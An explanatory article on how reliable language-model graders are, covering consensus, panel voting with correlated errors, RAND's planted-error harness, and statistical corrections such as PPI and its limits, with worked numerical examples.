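Claude Sonnet 5 wrote 4,000 scenarios, each with feedback, and the researchers kept back 200 for testing. They trained two coaches, Granite-4.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, on the rest. Five graders then scored the coaches' feedback for correctness, completeness, safety and four other qualities. Three were open models that a school could run on its own computers (Qwen3.8-27B, Gemma-4-31B-it and Granite-4.2-30B). The other two, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, were larger commercial models.

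| Step | What it checks | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Define | Which qualities a rubric can define | Seven qualities |
| 2. Audit | Missing, off-scale or constant scores | All five graders stay |
| 3. Compare | Whether local graders rank the responses as the commercial ones do | Qwen and Gemma stay, Granite goes |
| 4. Bias | Whether a grader favours its own model family or the source of the training data | No bias detected |
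| 5. Robustness | Whether the choice of coach depends on the grader | No clear difference between the coaches |
| 6. Experts | Whether graders agree with experts as well as experts agree with each other | Not yet carried out |

For the third step, DeShong and colleagues measured how similarly the two commercial graders ranked the responses, using a rank correlation (1 for the same order, 0 for unrelated orders). A local grader passed on a quality if its correlation with the commercial graders was not detectably lower than their correlation with each other. Of the seven qualities, Qwen failed only on following instructions, Gemma failed only on correctness, and Granite passed on only one. The researchers chose Qwen because its scores were closest to the commercial graders'.

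Noisy data make this test easier to pass. On relevance, Gemma's correlation was 0.16 lower than the commercial graders' 0.56, but Gemma passed because the uncertainty was so wide that the difference could have been zero. The standard was also low on safety, where the two commercial graders had a correlation of only 0.34 with each other.

Some accidental evidence suggests that Granite deserved to be dropped. One of the coaches sometimes failed to stop, and 35 of its responses ran on into text that was mostly repeated, unrelated or made up. The other four graders marked these responses far lower for relevance. Granite gave them 0.98 out of 1, almost the same as it gave normal responses, which is clearly wrong even to someone without dental training.

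DeShong and colleagues acknowledge that their screen can't establish whether any grader is correct, because graders can share a bias and agree with each other. For example, GPT-6.1 Sol alone flagged 39 responses as containing invented claims. It may have caught real errors that the others missed, or it may have raised false alarms, and only an expert can determine which. DeShong and colleagues also note that the scores don't show that either coach is clinically accurate or fit for students.

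### Consistency: repeating the same mistake

The easiest property to test is whether a grader gives the same verdict twice. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, had two small models score each response three times and compared the scores with the average of nine human raters. LLaMA-3-8B gave exactly the same score 97.3% of the time, but its scores correlated only weakly with the human ratings (0.275). Qwen2.5-7B was slightly less consistent, at 92.3%, though its correlation with the human ratings was slightly higher, at 0.340.

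A grader can be consistently wrong because its knowledge sits in its weights, which do not change between runs. If it has learned that the deadline for an appeal is 15 days when it is 10, it will keep rejecting the correct answer. Only the random choice of words varies, and developers can turn that off. The dental researchers did so for their local graders, and when they reran the cases in which a grader had failed to return a score, it failed on the same cases again.

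Inconsistency is more informative than consistency. If a grader judges the same answer twice and gives different pass-or-fail verdicts, one of them must be wrong, so a grader that contradicts itself on 10% of answers has an average error rate of at least 5%. But no level of consistency puts an upper limit on the error rate, and averaging many runs removes only the random part of the error.

### Consensus: measuring a grader against the others

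A grader's mistakes might show up when other graders disagree with it. *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study from Visa's research group, tested this on merchant risk. Payment networks sort businesses into more than 800 categories, such as grocery stores or telemarketing, and some attract much more fraud than others. Five models each described five levels of risk and named three typical categories for each level. Each model then scored all five sets of descriptions out of 10, ten times each.

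The study measures how far grader i is from the others on text j:

deviation(i, j) = score by i − average score by the other graders

The average leaves out grader i because its own score would otherwise pull the average towards it. For any text, the deviations of all the graders add up to zero. If every grader becomes one point more generous, no deviation changes. The measure can therefore show that one grader is more lenient than its peers, but it cannot detect leniency that they all share.

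To check for that, Wang and colleagues asked 26 payment professionals to score the same descriptions without knowing which model wrote them. The others' average in this table is calculated from the deviations the study reports.

| Descriptions by | Its own score | Average of the other four | Experts' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.08 | 9.39 | 8.88 |
| GPT-5.1 | 8.80 | 9.13 | 8.81 |
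| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9.34 | 8.57 | 8.20 |
| Grok 4 | 9.08 | 8.37 | 8.05 |
| Perplexity Sonar | 8.52 | 8.31 | 7.73 |

The consensus ranked the five texts in the same order as the experts did, which is a good result for a method that needs no experts. But the scores were too high, by an average of 0.46 points across all the graders. GPT-5.1 seemed to underrate its own text by 0.33 points compared with its peers' scores, but it differed from the experts by only 0.01. A team that used consensus to weed out harsh graders would therefore have been suspicious of a grader that was accurate, at least about its own text. GPT-6.1 Sol, with its 39 flags, could also be accurate despite appearing harsh.

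The experts are not a perfect standard either. All of them came from one payment network, they scored only five texts, and nothing establishes 8.81 as the true score for a description of risk. The network also has data on which categories suffer fraud and disputed payments, which allowed a harder test. Claude's risk levels had a rank correlation of 0.77 with four years of transaction data, the highest of the five models. GPT-5.1, which both the experts and the other graders had put second, came fourth with 0.56. Each correlation rests on about 15 categories, so the gap could be chance. Even so, Wang and colleagues go too far when they say that higher scores predicted a better match with the data.

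### What a panel's votes are worth

Combining several graders in a panel seems like an obvious improvement. Suppose five graders are each right 60% of the time and make their mistakes independently. The majority is right when three, four or five of them are right:

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.68

So the panel is right 68% of the time, and with 25 such graders it would be right about 85% of the time. This is the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. By the same theorem, if each of the five graders is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 32% of the time, and adding graders lowers that figure further. This happens on specialist questions that most models get wrong.

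Real sets of questions mix ones that graders usually get right with ones they usually get wrong. Suppose each grader is right 80% of the time on the easy half of the questions and 40% on the hard half, for an overall accuracy of 60%. A majority vote of five graders is right 94% of the time on the easy half and 32% on the hard half, or 63% overall. A huge panel would get nearly all the easy questions right and nearly all the hard ones wrong, so it would score about 50%, less than any of its members.

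Models do tend to fail on the same questions. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, cites a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues of more than 350 models, which agreed on wrong answers 60% of the time on some benchmarks. In his own test, nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct label was the majority choice of 100 people. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.39, and a standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

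n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

With the same correlation, no number of additional graders could raise this above 2.6.

If the graders had made their errors independently, at the same rates, their majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time. The real panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member and an average of about 67.5% across its nine models. On two other datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. But a team without an answer key can't tell which member is best, and on the first dataset the panel would have been 4 or 5 points more accurate, on average, than a member picked at random.

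Even when all nine models agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent votes would almost never be unanimously wrong. Some of these errors are probably debatable, because people often disagree about such sentences, but Kohli found that this kind of difficulty explained only a small part of the shortfall.

Better models still tend to make the same errors as each other. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested graders on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time. But their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent graders would. Their three votes therefore provided only about as much evidence as 1.4 independent votes.

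| Panel | Members | Independent votes | Majority right: RewardBench | Majority right: safety pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open models, two prompts each | 10 | 3.8 | 60% | 66% |
| GPT, Claude and Grok | 3 | 1.4 | 93% | 68% |
| Six frontier and five open models | 11 | 3.8 | 92% | 71% |

Choosing graders from different companies hardly helped, since frontier models from different providers shared errors about as much as three Gemini models did. Mixing strong and weak models gave more independent votes because their errors were almost unrelated, but many of the added votes were wrong. The mixed panel did better than the three frontier models on the safety pairs and slightly worse on RewardBench. On the safety pairs, majority voting lowered the three frontier models' accuracy from an individual average of 71% to 68%.

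Correlated votes can also make a difference between two candidates look more certain than it is if an analyst treats, for example, ten graders' votes on 100 questions as 1,000 separate observations. In up to 28% of the comparisons that Hossain and colleagues simulated, counting every vote separately produced a statistically significant winner when counting each question once did not.

None of these tests used specialist questions. Models' errors may well be even more alike on such questions if the models lack the same facts because those facts are missing from public text, but nobody seems to have measured this. Disagreement within a panel is still useful because it means at least one member is wrong, and an expert can check those cases first.

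### Planted errors: RAND's harness

A tester who plants an error knows it is there, so planted errors can test competence without a full answer key. *Judge Reliability Harness*, which the American research institute RAND released in February 2026, is an open-source program for building such tests. It takes outputs that already have verdicts and has a model rewrite them. Some edits, such as changing the layout, paraphrasing the text or making it longer, should not change the verdict. Others should reverse it, because they turn an answer that meets the rubric into one that violates it. The program also repeats some items unchanged. A person can accept, correct or reject every edit.

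RAND tried it on four graders: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick. HarmBench and FORTRESS contain responses to dangerous requests, and FORTRESS focuses on national security. For both, the grader decides whether a response breaks the rules. Persuade contains school essays, which the grader marks from 1 to 6. The table shows how often the four graders, on average, gave the expected verdict.

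| Edit | HarmBench | FORTRESS | Persuade |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (repeated item) | 68% | 83% | 38% |
| Layout changed (average of three edits) | 56% | 78% | 43% |
| Paraphrased | 72% | 58% | 60% |
| Lengthened | 77% | 65% | 43% |
| Verdict reversed | 63% | 50% | Not tested |

The clearest sign of weak competence comes from FORTRESS, where the graders gave the expected verdict on 83% of repeated items but detected only half of the edits that should have reversed it. On HarmBench the two figures are close, so the graders had trouble with the material in general, not just with planted errors.

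*Judge Reliability Harness* concludes that changes of layout disturb graders more than changes of wording, but the evidence for this is weak. A grader passes only if it gives the expected score, so it can fail because it already disagreed with that score before the change. On Persuade, the graders did slightly better after a change of layout than on unedited essays. Each test also used only 10 to 16 items, so one item can move a grader's result by up to 10 points.

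The fourth benchmark, AgentHarm, contains records of AI agents carrying out harmful tasks in several steps. Three graders each flagged 14 of the 16 records that the program had edited to break the rubric, and Claude Opus 4.5, which replaced Sonnet here, flagged 11. Gemini wrongly rejected records that met the rubric more often than the other graders did, at 4 of 16. The best panel of three was right 90.6% of the time, the same as GPT-4o alone.

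### A model can plant only the errors it understands

GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, wrote the edits for the first three benchmarks, and Gemini 3 Pro checked most of them. That may be good enough for school essays or obviously dangerous instructions, but in a specialist field it makes the test circular, because writing a realistic error requires knowing what makes an answer right.

In the Polish procurement case, the appeal depended on whether Article 107(2) or Article 107(3) applied. A model that can't tell which applies can still plant errors in a judgment by changing a date, swapping the parties' names or reversing the conclusion. But it will not plant the mistake Bielik actually made, which was to apply paragraph 3 with a convincing explanation. A grader that also can't tell which paragraph applies could catch every planted error and still approve Bielik's reasoning.

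The model may also believe a false rule and "correct" a right answer into a wrong one, and the test will then penalise the grader that objects. A second model can check the edits, but it may share the misunderstanding, for the same reasons that panels are unreliable. Human reviewers catch such edits only if they know the field. RAND's reviewers changed at least one message in 14 of the 16 agent records that the program had edited to break the rubric, so even ordinary material needed a lot of correction.

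Planting errors by fixed rules avoids some of these problems. *BabelJudge* (2026), which tests graders in several languages, makes answers worse by cutting sentences, altering numbers or deleting names. A program can make these changes to a drilling report without help from a drilling expert. But random changes are often easy to spot, and a rule can't produce a wrong legal argument. Someone also has to know that the original answer is right.

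The most useful errors to plant are those that practitioners meet in their work. An instructor could list the 20 misdiagnoses her students make most often, and a model could insert them into otherwise good feedback. This takes much less of her time than grading hundreds of responses. A grader that misses many of these errors is clearly unfit for the job, but catching all 20 doesn't show that it would catch other mistakes.

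### Executive decisions: unknown answers and contested ones

Business decisions often have no right answer, whereas everything so far has assumed that one exists, even if nobody has written it down. For *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026), 47 professionals wrote 413 questions from cases they had worked on. They gave each question a checklist of 5 to 10 points that a good answer should cover. Six models answered the questions, and two experts graded every answer, which took more than 4,000 hours. The experts scored five general qualities from 1 to 5, marked the checklist and ranked the answers. DeepSeek V4-Pro, a frontier model from a company whose models were not among the six, graded the answers in the same way.

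The study measures agreement between rankings with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that two raters put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. By this measure, DeepSeek, the model grader, agreed with a single expert more than two experts agreed with each other. Tau was 0.47 between DeepSeek and an expert, which means they ordered nearly three pairs in four the same way. Between two experts it was 0.34, or roughly two pairs in three.

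Arnal and colleagues warn against taking this as a success, because DeepSeek exaggerated the differences between models. The experts' average scores and DeepSeek's put the six models in the same order, but the experts' ran from 3.04 for Mistral Large to 4.14 for Claude Fable 5, while DeepSeek's ran from 2.72 to 4.54. Arnal and colleagues suggest that this wider spread produced the higher correlation. That can't be the whole explanation, since tau depends only on order, which stretching a scale doesn't change. A simpler possibility is that each expert's ranking combines a shared view of quality with personal opinions, and that DeepSeek's ranking mostly reflects the shared view. DeepSeek's ranking would then be closer to each expert's than the experts' rankings are to each other. A grader like that is useful for ranking models, but its scores leave out the differences of opinion that a manager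 might want to hear.

These differences were large on one question, in which a German grocery chain must choose whether to open 300 stores in northern Italy, form a joint venture there, or invest mainly in its German stores and run a small Italian trial. A model wrote a memo recommending the German option. One expert gave the memo an average of 4.2 out of 5 for the general qualities, and the other gave it 1.8. But they nearly agreed on the checklist, awarding 2 and 1.5 points out of 8.

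A calculation can settle whether the chain can borrow enough for the 300 new stores in the memo. The plan costs €1.45 billion, and the chain's debt limit leaves room for about €360 million, so a grader that gets this wrong has made a provable error. Competent managers differ, however, on how much risk the chain should accept in Italy. Arnal and colleagues argue that such work still has a professional standard and that practitioners can recognise when an answer meets it, but several answers may do so.

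When the right answer is unknown, a team needs more knowledge, whether from a document, a measurement or a specialist. The graders' true-positive and true-negative rates are still well defined, even if nobody has measured them. When the answer is contested, those rates depend on whose verdict counts as correct. The team can choose one standard and say so, as an exam board does, or collect several experts' verdicts and check whether the grader's verdict falls within their range. If the team treated the majority view as the truth, it would count a defensible minority opinion as a mistake.

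When it isn't obvious which kind of question one has, a practical test is to show the experts who disagree the same sources and let them discuss the case. If one changes her mind because she had overlooked a rule, the answer was merely unknown. The dental coach's feedback probably raises both kinds of question. An instructor could settle most of GPT-6.1 Sol's 39 lone flags by checking whether the coach had invented something about the patient, but two good instructors might never agree on how bluntly to tell a student that she had missed a diagnosis.

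## Correcting a weak grader with a small sample of expert labels

Experts rarely have time to label more than a few hundred outputs, while a grader can score many thousands. We can use the experts' labels to estimate how often the grader passes a wrong output and how often it fails a correct one. This doesn't make the grader more competent, but it lets us correct its pass rate to estimate the true one. If the grader is weak, though, this estimate can be worse than the average of the experts' labels alone.

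### Working back from the pass rate

The correction starts from the earlier formula for a grader's pass rate q, with p as the true share of correct outputs:

q = p × TPR + (1 − p) × (1 − TNR)

Collecting the terms in p gives q = (1 − TNR) + p × J, with J = TPR + TNR − 1 as before. Solving for p gives the correction, known in statistics as the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

p = (q + TNR − 1) / J

If the grader in the earlier example, with both rates at 0.6, passes 56% of a candidate's answers, then p = (0.56 + 0.6 − 1) / 0.2 = 0.80.

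Suppose the TPR is really 0.65. Then J is 0.25 and p = 0.16 / 0.25 = 0.64, so a 5-point error in one rate has moved the estimate by 16 points. A grader with both rates at 0.9 would pass 74% of the same candidate's answers, and the correction would again give 0.80. If that grader's TPR is really 0.95, the estimate becomes 0.64 / 0.85 = 0.75, a change of only 5 points.

The difference comes from dividing by J. A small error e in the TPR moves the estimate by about e × p / J, and the same error in the TNR moves it by about e × (1 − p) / J. When J is zero, the grader passes the same share of answers however good the candidate is, so no correction exists.

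Small samples produce errors much larger than 5 points. If experts label 100 answers and find 80 correct, the weak grader's TPR is estimated from 80 answers and its TNR from 20. The 95% margins of error are about 11 and 21 points, which leaves the corrected pass rate uncertain by nearly 50 points in either direction. The experts' 100 labels alone would give the true rate to within 8 points. So this form of correction makes sense mainly when TPR and TNR come from a large existing set of labels, such as labels on earlier candidates.

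### Fourteen graders of programming feedback

Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, mostly at the National University of Singapore, tried correcting model graders with a small sample of expert labels in *Beyond Consensus* (2025). They had 14 models write feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students. The same 14 models then judged whether each piece of feedback was valid. Human experts also judged the feedback from six of the models. Labelling the feedback from five of those six took about 200 hours, or 40 hours per model.

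Most graders accepted over 96% of the valid feedback and rejected under 25% of the invalid feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rejection rate for invalid feedback, at 53.5%, but also the lowest acceptance rate for valid feedback, at 83.8%. Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so a grader that accepted 96% of the valid feedback and rejected 25% of the invalid feedback would be right on 91% of items, and one that accepted everything would be right on 92%.

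With those two rates, J is 0.21. If one candidate is right 60% of the time and another 90%, the grader marks 88% and 94% of their answers correct, so a 30-point difference shrinks to about 6 points. The six labelled candidates ranged only from 86.5% to 95.4%, so this grader would score the best and worst less than 2 points apart.

Jain and colleagues first tried voting. A simple majority of the 14 graders misjudged one candidate's share of valid feedback by 14.8 points, partly because almost a tenth of the verdicts were missing or unusable. Repairing many of those verdicts reduced the largest error to 4.8 points. A "minority veto", which rejects an item if at least four graders reject it, reduced the largest error to 2.8 points.

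The veto did not make the panel much better at finding mistakes. Its TPR was 95.5% and its TNR 30.9%. For a candidate that is right 92.5% of the time, the panel wrongly accepts about 5 items in 100 and wrongly rejects about 4, so the errors almost cancel out. For a candidate that is right only 60% of the time, the panel would estimate its accuracy at 85%. The researchers also needed the human labels to find that four was the best threshold. More than a quarter of the invalid items got past all 14 graders, so no voting rule could have caught them.

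Their second remedy applies the pass-rate equation to every pair of candidate and grader. This gives 196 observed pass rates and 42 unknowns, which are the 14 candidates' true rates and each grader's TPR and TNR. A regression estimates the unknowns by fitting the observed pass rates as closely as possible while staying close to the human labels wherever these exist.

Without any human labels, the regression was wrong by as much as 15.8 points. Each pass rate is a constant plus J × p, so one can stretch or shift all the candidates' true rates, adjust the graders' rates to compensate, and get the same pass rates. The regression therefore needs labels to fix the scale. With one labelled candidate, it matched the best voting rule, and with five, the error fell to 1.2 points.

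The regression's 1.2-point error is an average over six tests, each fitted on five of the labelled candidates and tested on the sixth, whereas the veto's 2.8 points is the worst of six. The candidates were also so alike that ignoring the graders and guessing that each candidate equals the average of the other five would have given an average error of 2.3 points. The regression roughly halves that error, a real gain but a smaller one than the drop from 15.8 points suggests.

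The method also assumes that a grader has the same TPR and TNR for every candidate. Jain and colleagues call this a strong assumption and note that a grader's ability to spot a mistake may depend on which model made it.

### Prediction-powered inference

One can avoid that assumption by labelling some of the new candidate's own outputs. Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines a few such labels with the grader's verdicts on many more outputs:

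estimate = grader's pass rate on the many + (experts' pass rate on the few − grader's pass rate on the few)

Suppose the grader passes 56% of 10,000 answers. Experts label another 100, chosen at random, and pass 80 of them. The grader passes 55 of the same 100. The estimated true pass rate is 56% + (80% − 55%) = 81%. The method measures the grader's average error on the expert-labelled answers and subtracts it, without estimating the TPR or TNR, so the estimate is unbiased however bad the grader is.

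The corrected estimate can still be imprecise. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives its variance from the grader's two rates. If D is the share of outputs on which the grader and the experts disagree, and B is the grader's average error, then m labels contribute a variance of (D − B²) / m. For the weak grader this is 0.34 / m, whereas an estimate from the labels alone has a variance of p(1 − p) / m, or 0.16 / m. Plain PPI is therefore less precise than using the labels alone, because the disagreements add more noise than the grader's verdicts remove.

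A later version, PPI++, fixes this by mixing the PPI estimate with the plain average of the experts' labels. It gives PPI less weight when the grader's verdicts are less correlated with those labels. In this example, the weight on PPI is about 0.13 for the weak grader and 0.67 for the one with rates of 0.9.

The table gives approximate 95% margins of error, worked out from the formulas, for a candidate that is right 80% of the time. Experts have labelled 100 of its answers, and the grader has judged an unlimited number.

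| Method | Grader with both rates at 0.6 | Grader with both rates at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' labels alone | ±8 points | ±8 points |
| Correction using rates from the same 100 labels | ±48 points | ±7 points |
| PPI | ±11 points | ±6 points |
| PPI++ | ±8 points | ±5 points |

PPI++ is the best method in both columns, but with the weak grader it is barely better than using the expert labels alone. Adding the weak grader's scores to 100 expert labels is about as informative as adding three more expert labels.

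### Why a weak grader saves at most half the labels

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, asked how much any such method could save. They proved that a grader no more accurate than the candidate can at best halve the number of expert labels needed. The conditions, as Dorner and colleagues state them, are these:

- The expert's label and the grader's verdict are both yes or no, and p, TPR and TNR all lie strictly between 0 and 1.
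- Experts label a random sample of the candidate's outputs. The grader judges these and any number of other outputs drawn independently in the same way.
- The method is unbiased and treats the grader as a black box, without modelling how its errors vary from question to question.
- The grader agrees with the experts on a share A of this candidate's outputs, where 0.5 ≤ A ≤ p.

The last condition compares how often the grader judges correctly with how often the candidate answers correctly. For example, it holds when the grader judges 90% of the candidate's answers correctly and 92% of those answers are right.

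To see why the limit holds, imagine that the grader has sorted an unlimited number of answers into a passed pile and a failed pile. Their relative sizes are then known exactly, and the experts only have to find what share of each pile is correct. Call these shares a for the passed pile and c for the failed one. The variance per label is

R = q × a(1 − a) + (1 − q) × c(1 − c)

compared with p(1 − p) without the grader. Dorner and colleagues prove, using a standard lower bound on the variance of an estimator, that no unbiased method can do better than this.

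The grader is right about the correct answers it passes and the incorrect answers it fails, so its accuracy is A = q × a + (1 − q)(1 − c). The candidate's accuracy is the share of all answers that are correct, p = q × a + (1 − q) × c. A ≤ p exactly when c is at least one half, so when a grader is no more accurate than the candidate, at least half of the answers it fails are correct. Since A is at least 0.5, at least half of the answers it passes must be correct too.

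For any share x of at least one half, x(1 − x) is at least (1 − x) / 2. Applying this to both piles shows that R is at least (1 − p) / 2, half the overall share of wrong answers. Since p(1 − p) is at most 1 − p, R is also at least half of p(1 − p). Variance is inversely proportional to the number of labels, so n labels used with the grader are at most as precise as 2n labels without it.

Most graders that meet the conditions fall well short of this. Suppose a candidate gets 900 of 1,000 answers right, and a grader fails 100 answers, 50 of which are wrong. The grader judges 90% of the answers correctly and catches half of the mistakes, yet 100 expert labels combined with its grades are only as useful as 125 expert labels alone. To get close to 200, a grader would have to catch every mistake, wrongly fail no more answers than the candidate gets wrong, and be grading a candidate that is almost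 always right. With the typical grader in the Singapore study, 100 labels would be as useful as about 106.

The largest possible gain in any particular case is 1 / (1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the grader's verdicts and the experts' labels, and

ρ² = J² × p(1 − p) / (q(1 − q))

Dorner and colleagues calculated this gain for models from 2023 and 2024. On MMLU, it stayed below two except when the strongest models graded Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. On MT-Bench, it was below two for every candidate. Using the probability that a grader assigned to an answer, instead of a yes or no, raised the gain somewhat, but it was still below two when the candidate was stronger than the grader.

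Newer graders don't necessarily do better. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with people's preferences between chatbot answers 68% of the time. If each side wins about half of the comparisons, adding GPT-5.2's verdicts to 100 human votes gives at most as precise an estimate as about 116 human votes alone. The paper's method uses another model to predict where GPT-5.2 and people will agree, and filters out the less reliable verdicts.

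The limit does not apply when grading is much easier than answering. If a grader makes a fraction ε as many mistakes as the candidate, the maximum gain is 2 / ε, so a grader that makes half as many mistakes could make each expert label worth up to four. Reference answers and rubrics can help a grader make fewer mistakes than the candidate because they supply knowledge the candidate didn't have. The Mayo Clinic grader, which had the hospital's approved guidance, judged 93% of responses correctly, while the assistant was right on 72%. By the formula, 100 physicians' labels combined with that grader's verdicts could be worth about 335 labels. Writing a good reference may therefore save more expert time than improving the correction method.

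Another possible way around the limit is to divide the questions into groups and estimate each one separately, since a grader that is weaker overall may be stronger on some subjects. This rarely helped in practice. When GPT-4 graded two stronger models, the gain stayed below two in all 57 MMLU subjects.

### Limiting the grader's error rates

Shen, Balashankar and colleagues at University College London and Google DeepMind accept some bias to get a little more out of a small number of labels (*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, 2026). They start from maximum likelihood, which finds the values of p, TPR and TNR that make the observed counts most probable. Labelled outputs are counted in four groups, according to whether the output is correct and whether the grader passed it. Unlabelled outputs are counted only as passed or failed.

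With few labels, the fitted TPR and TNR can drift to implausible values, so Shen and colleagues restrict each to a range calculated from the labelled outputs. If experts find 20 incorrect outputs and the grader has rejected 12 of them, the TNR must stay between roughly 47% and 71%. Each range is a 75% credible interval, meaning that the true rate has a 75% probability of lying inside it, assuming every rate was equally likely before the labels were seen. More labels narrow the ranges.

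On a dataset of unsafe responses, the method reduced the mean squared error by around 9% compared with PPI++ and similar methods. A second version, which groups outputs by the grader's confidence and estimates each group separately, reduced it by over 30% when labels were scarce. On a dataset of toxic comments, the two versions reduced it by up to 9% and 23%. Squared error is roughly inversely proportional to the number of labels, so a 9% reduction is like having 10% more labels, and a 30% reduction about 43% more. Needing fewer labels is useful when a specialist provides them, but these figures are the best cases, and the tasks were general ones.

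The method assumes that the labelled and unlabelled outputs are independent samples from the same candidate, and that every output is either acceptable or not. Its improvement over PPI++ depends on the restrictions, because without them maximum likelihood is no more precise in large samples. Restrictions that are fixed in advance and wrong produce a bias that more data won't remove, so with enough labels the unrestricted method does better. When most outputs are correct, a wrong limit on the TPR causes the most error, which agrees with the error formula for the simple correction. Shen and colleagues use the same labels to set the ranges and to fit the model. Their theory doesn't cover this double use, although it worked well in their experiments.

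### Single verdicts and changing error rates

All of these methods repair an average and leave the individual verdicts as they were. Take the grader with both rates at 0.6 again, and 1,000 answers of which 800 are correct. It passes 560 answers, and 480 of these are correct. It fails 440, and 320 of these are correct:

| | Chance that the answer is correct |
|---|---|
| Before grading | 80% |
| After a pass | 86% |
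| After a fail | 73% |

Corrected pass rates help a team choose between candidate systems or decide whether a system is good enough to introduce. But a hospital could correct this grader's pass rate to exactly 80% and still not know which patients had received wrong advice. The grader's individual verdicts don't settle this either. If it fails the advice an engineer received about her pump, that advice is still more likely to be right than wrong, so someone has to check the answer itself before making a decision about one patient or one machine.

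Correction can make an average less accurate if the grader's error rates have changed since the experts labelled their sample. The maths grader described earlier rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong solutions but only 17% of a stronger model's. Suppose it accepts 90% of correct solutions from both, and the stronger model is right 80% of the time. It would then accept 88.6% of the stronger model's solutions. Correcting this pass rate with the TNR measured on the weak model gives (0.886 + 0.68 − 1) / 0.58 = 0.98, which increases the overestimate from 9 percentage points to 18.

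PPI avoids this error because experts label outputs from the candidate under test, but every new candidate needs new labels. The labelled cases must also resemble the cases of interest. If a hospital's physicians label routine questions because these are quick to check, and the grader is worse on questions about drug interactions, the correction will be too small for those questions, where it matters most.

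Jain and colleagues suggest saving effort by labelling the outputs on which graders disagree most. This finds mistakes faster, but the labelled outputs are no longer a random sample, so the formulas above must be adjusted for how the outputs were chosen. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most work on PPI for evaluating models assumes a fixed sampling scheme, and develops a version for ranking models when earlier results influence which pairs people compare next.

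Random sampling finds few rare cases. If 2% of a system's answers concern doses for children, a random sample of 200 labels will contain about four of them, too few for a reliable estimate of accuracy on that group. A hospital that cares about those answers has to sample them separately and collect enough labels for such an estimate. For serious matters, it may do better to have experts check every one. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026), which works out how many human labels a given precision requires, accepts replacing human ratings with a model's only where the stakes are low and the quality being rated is well defined. For safety and mental health, it keeps expert ratings as the standard.
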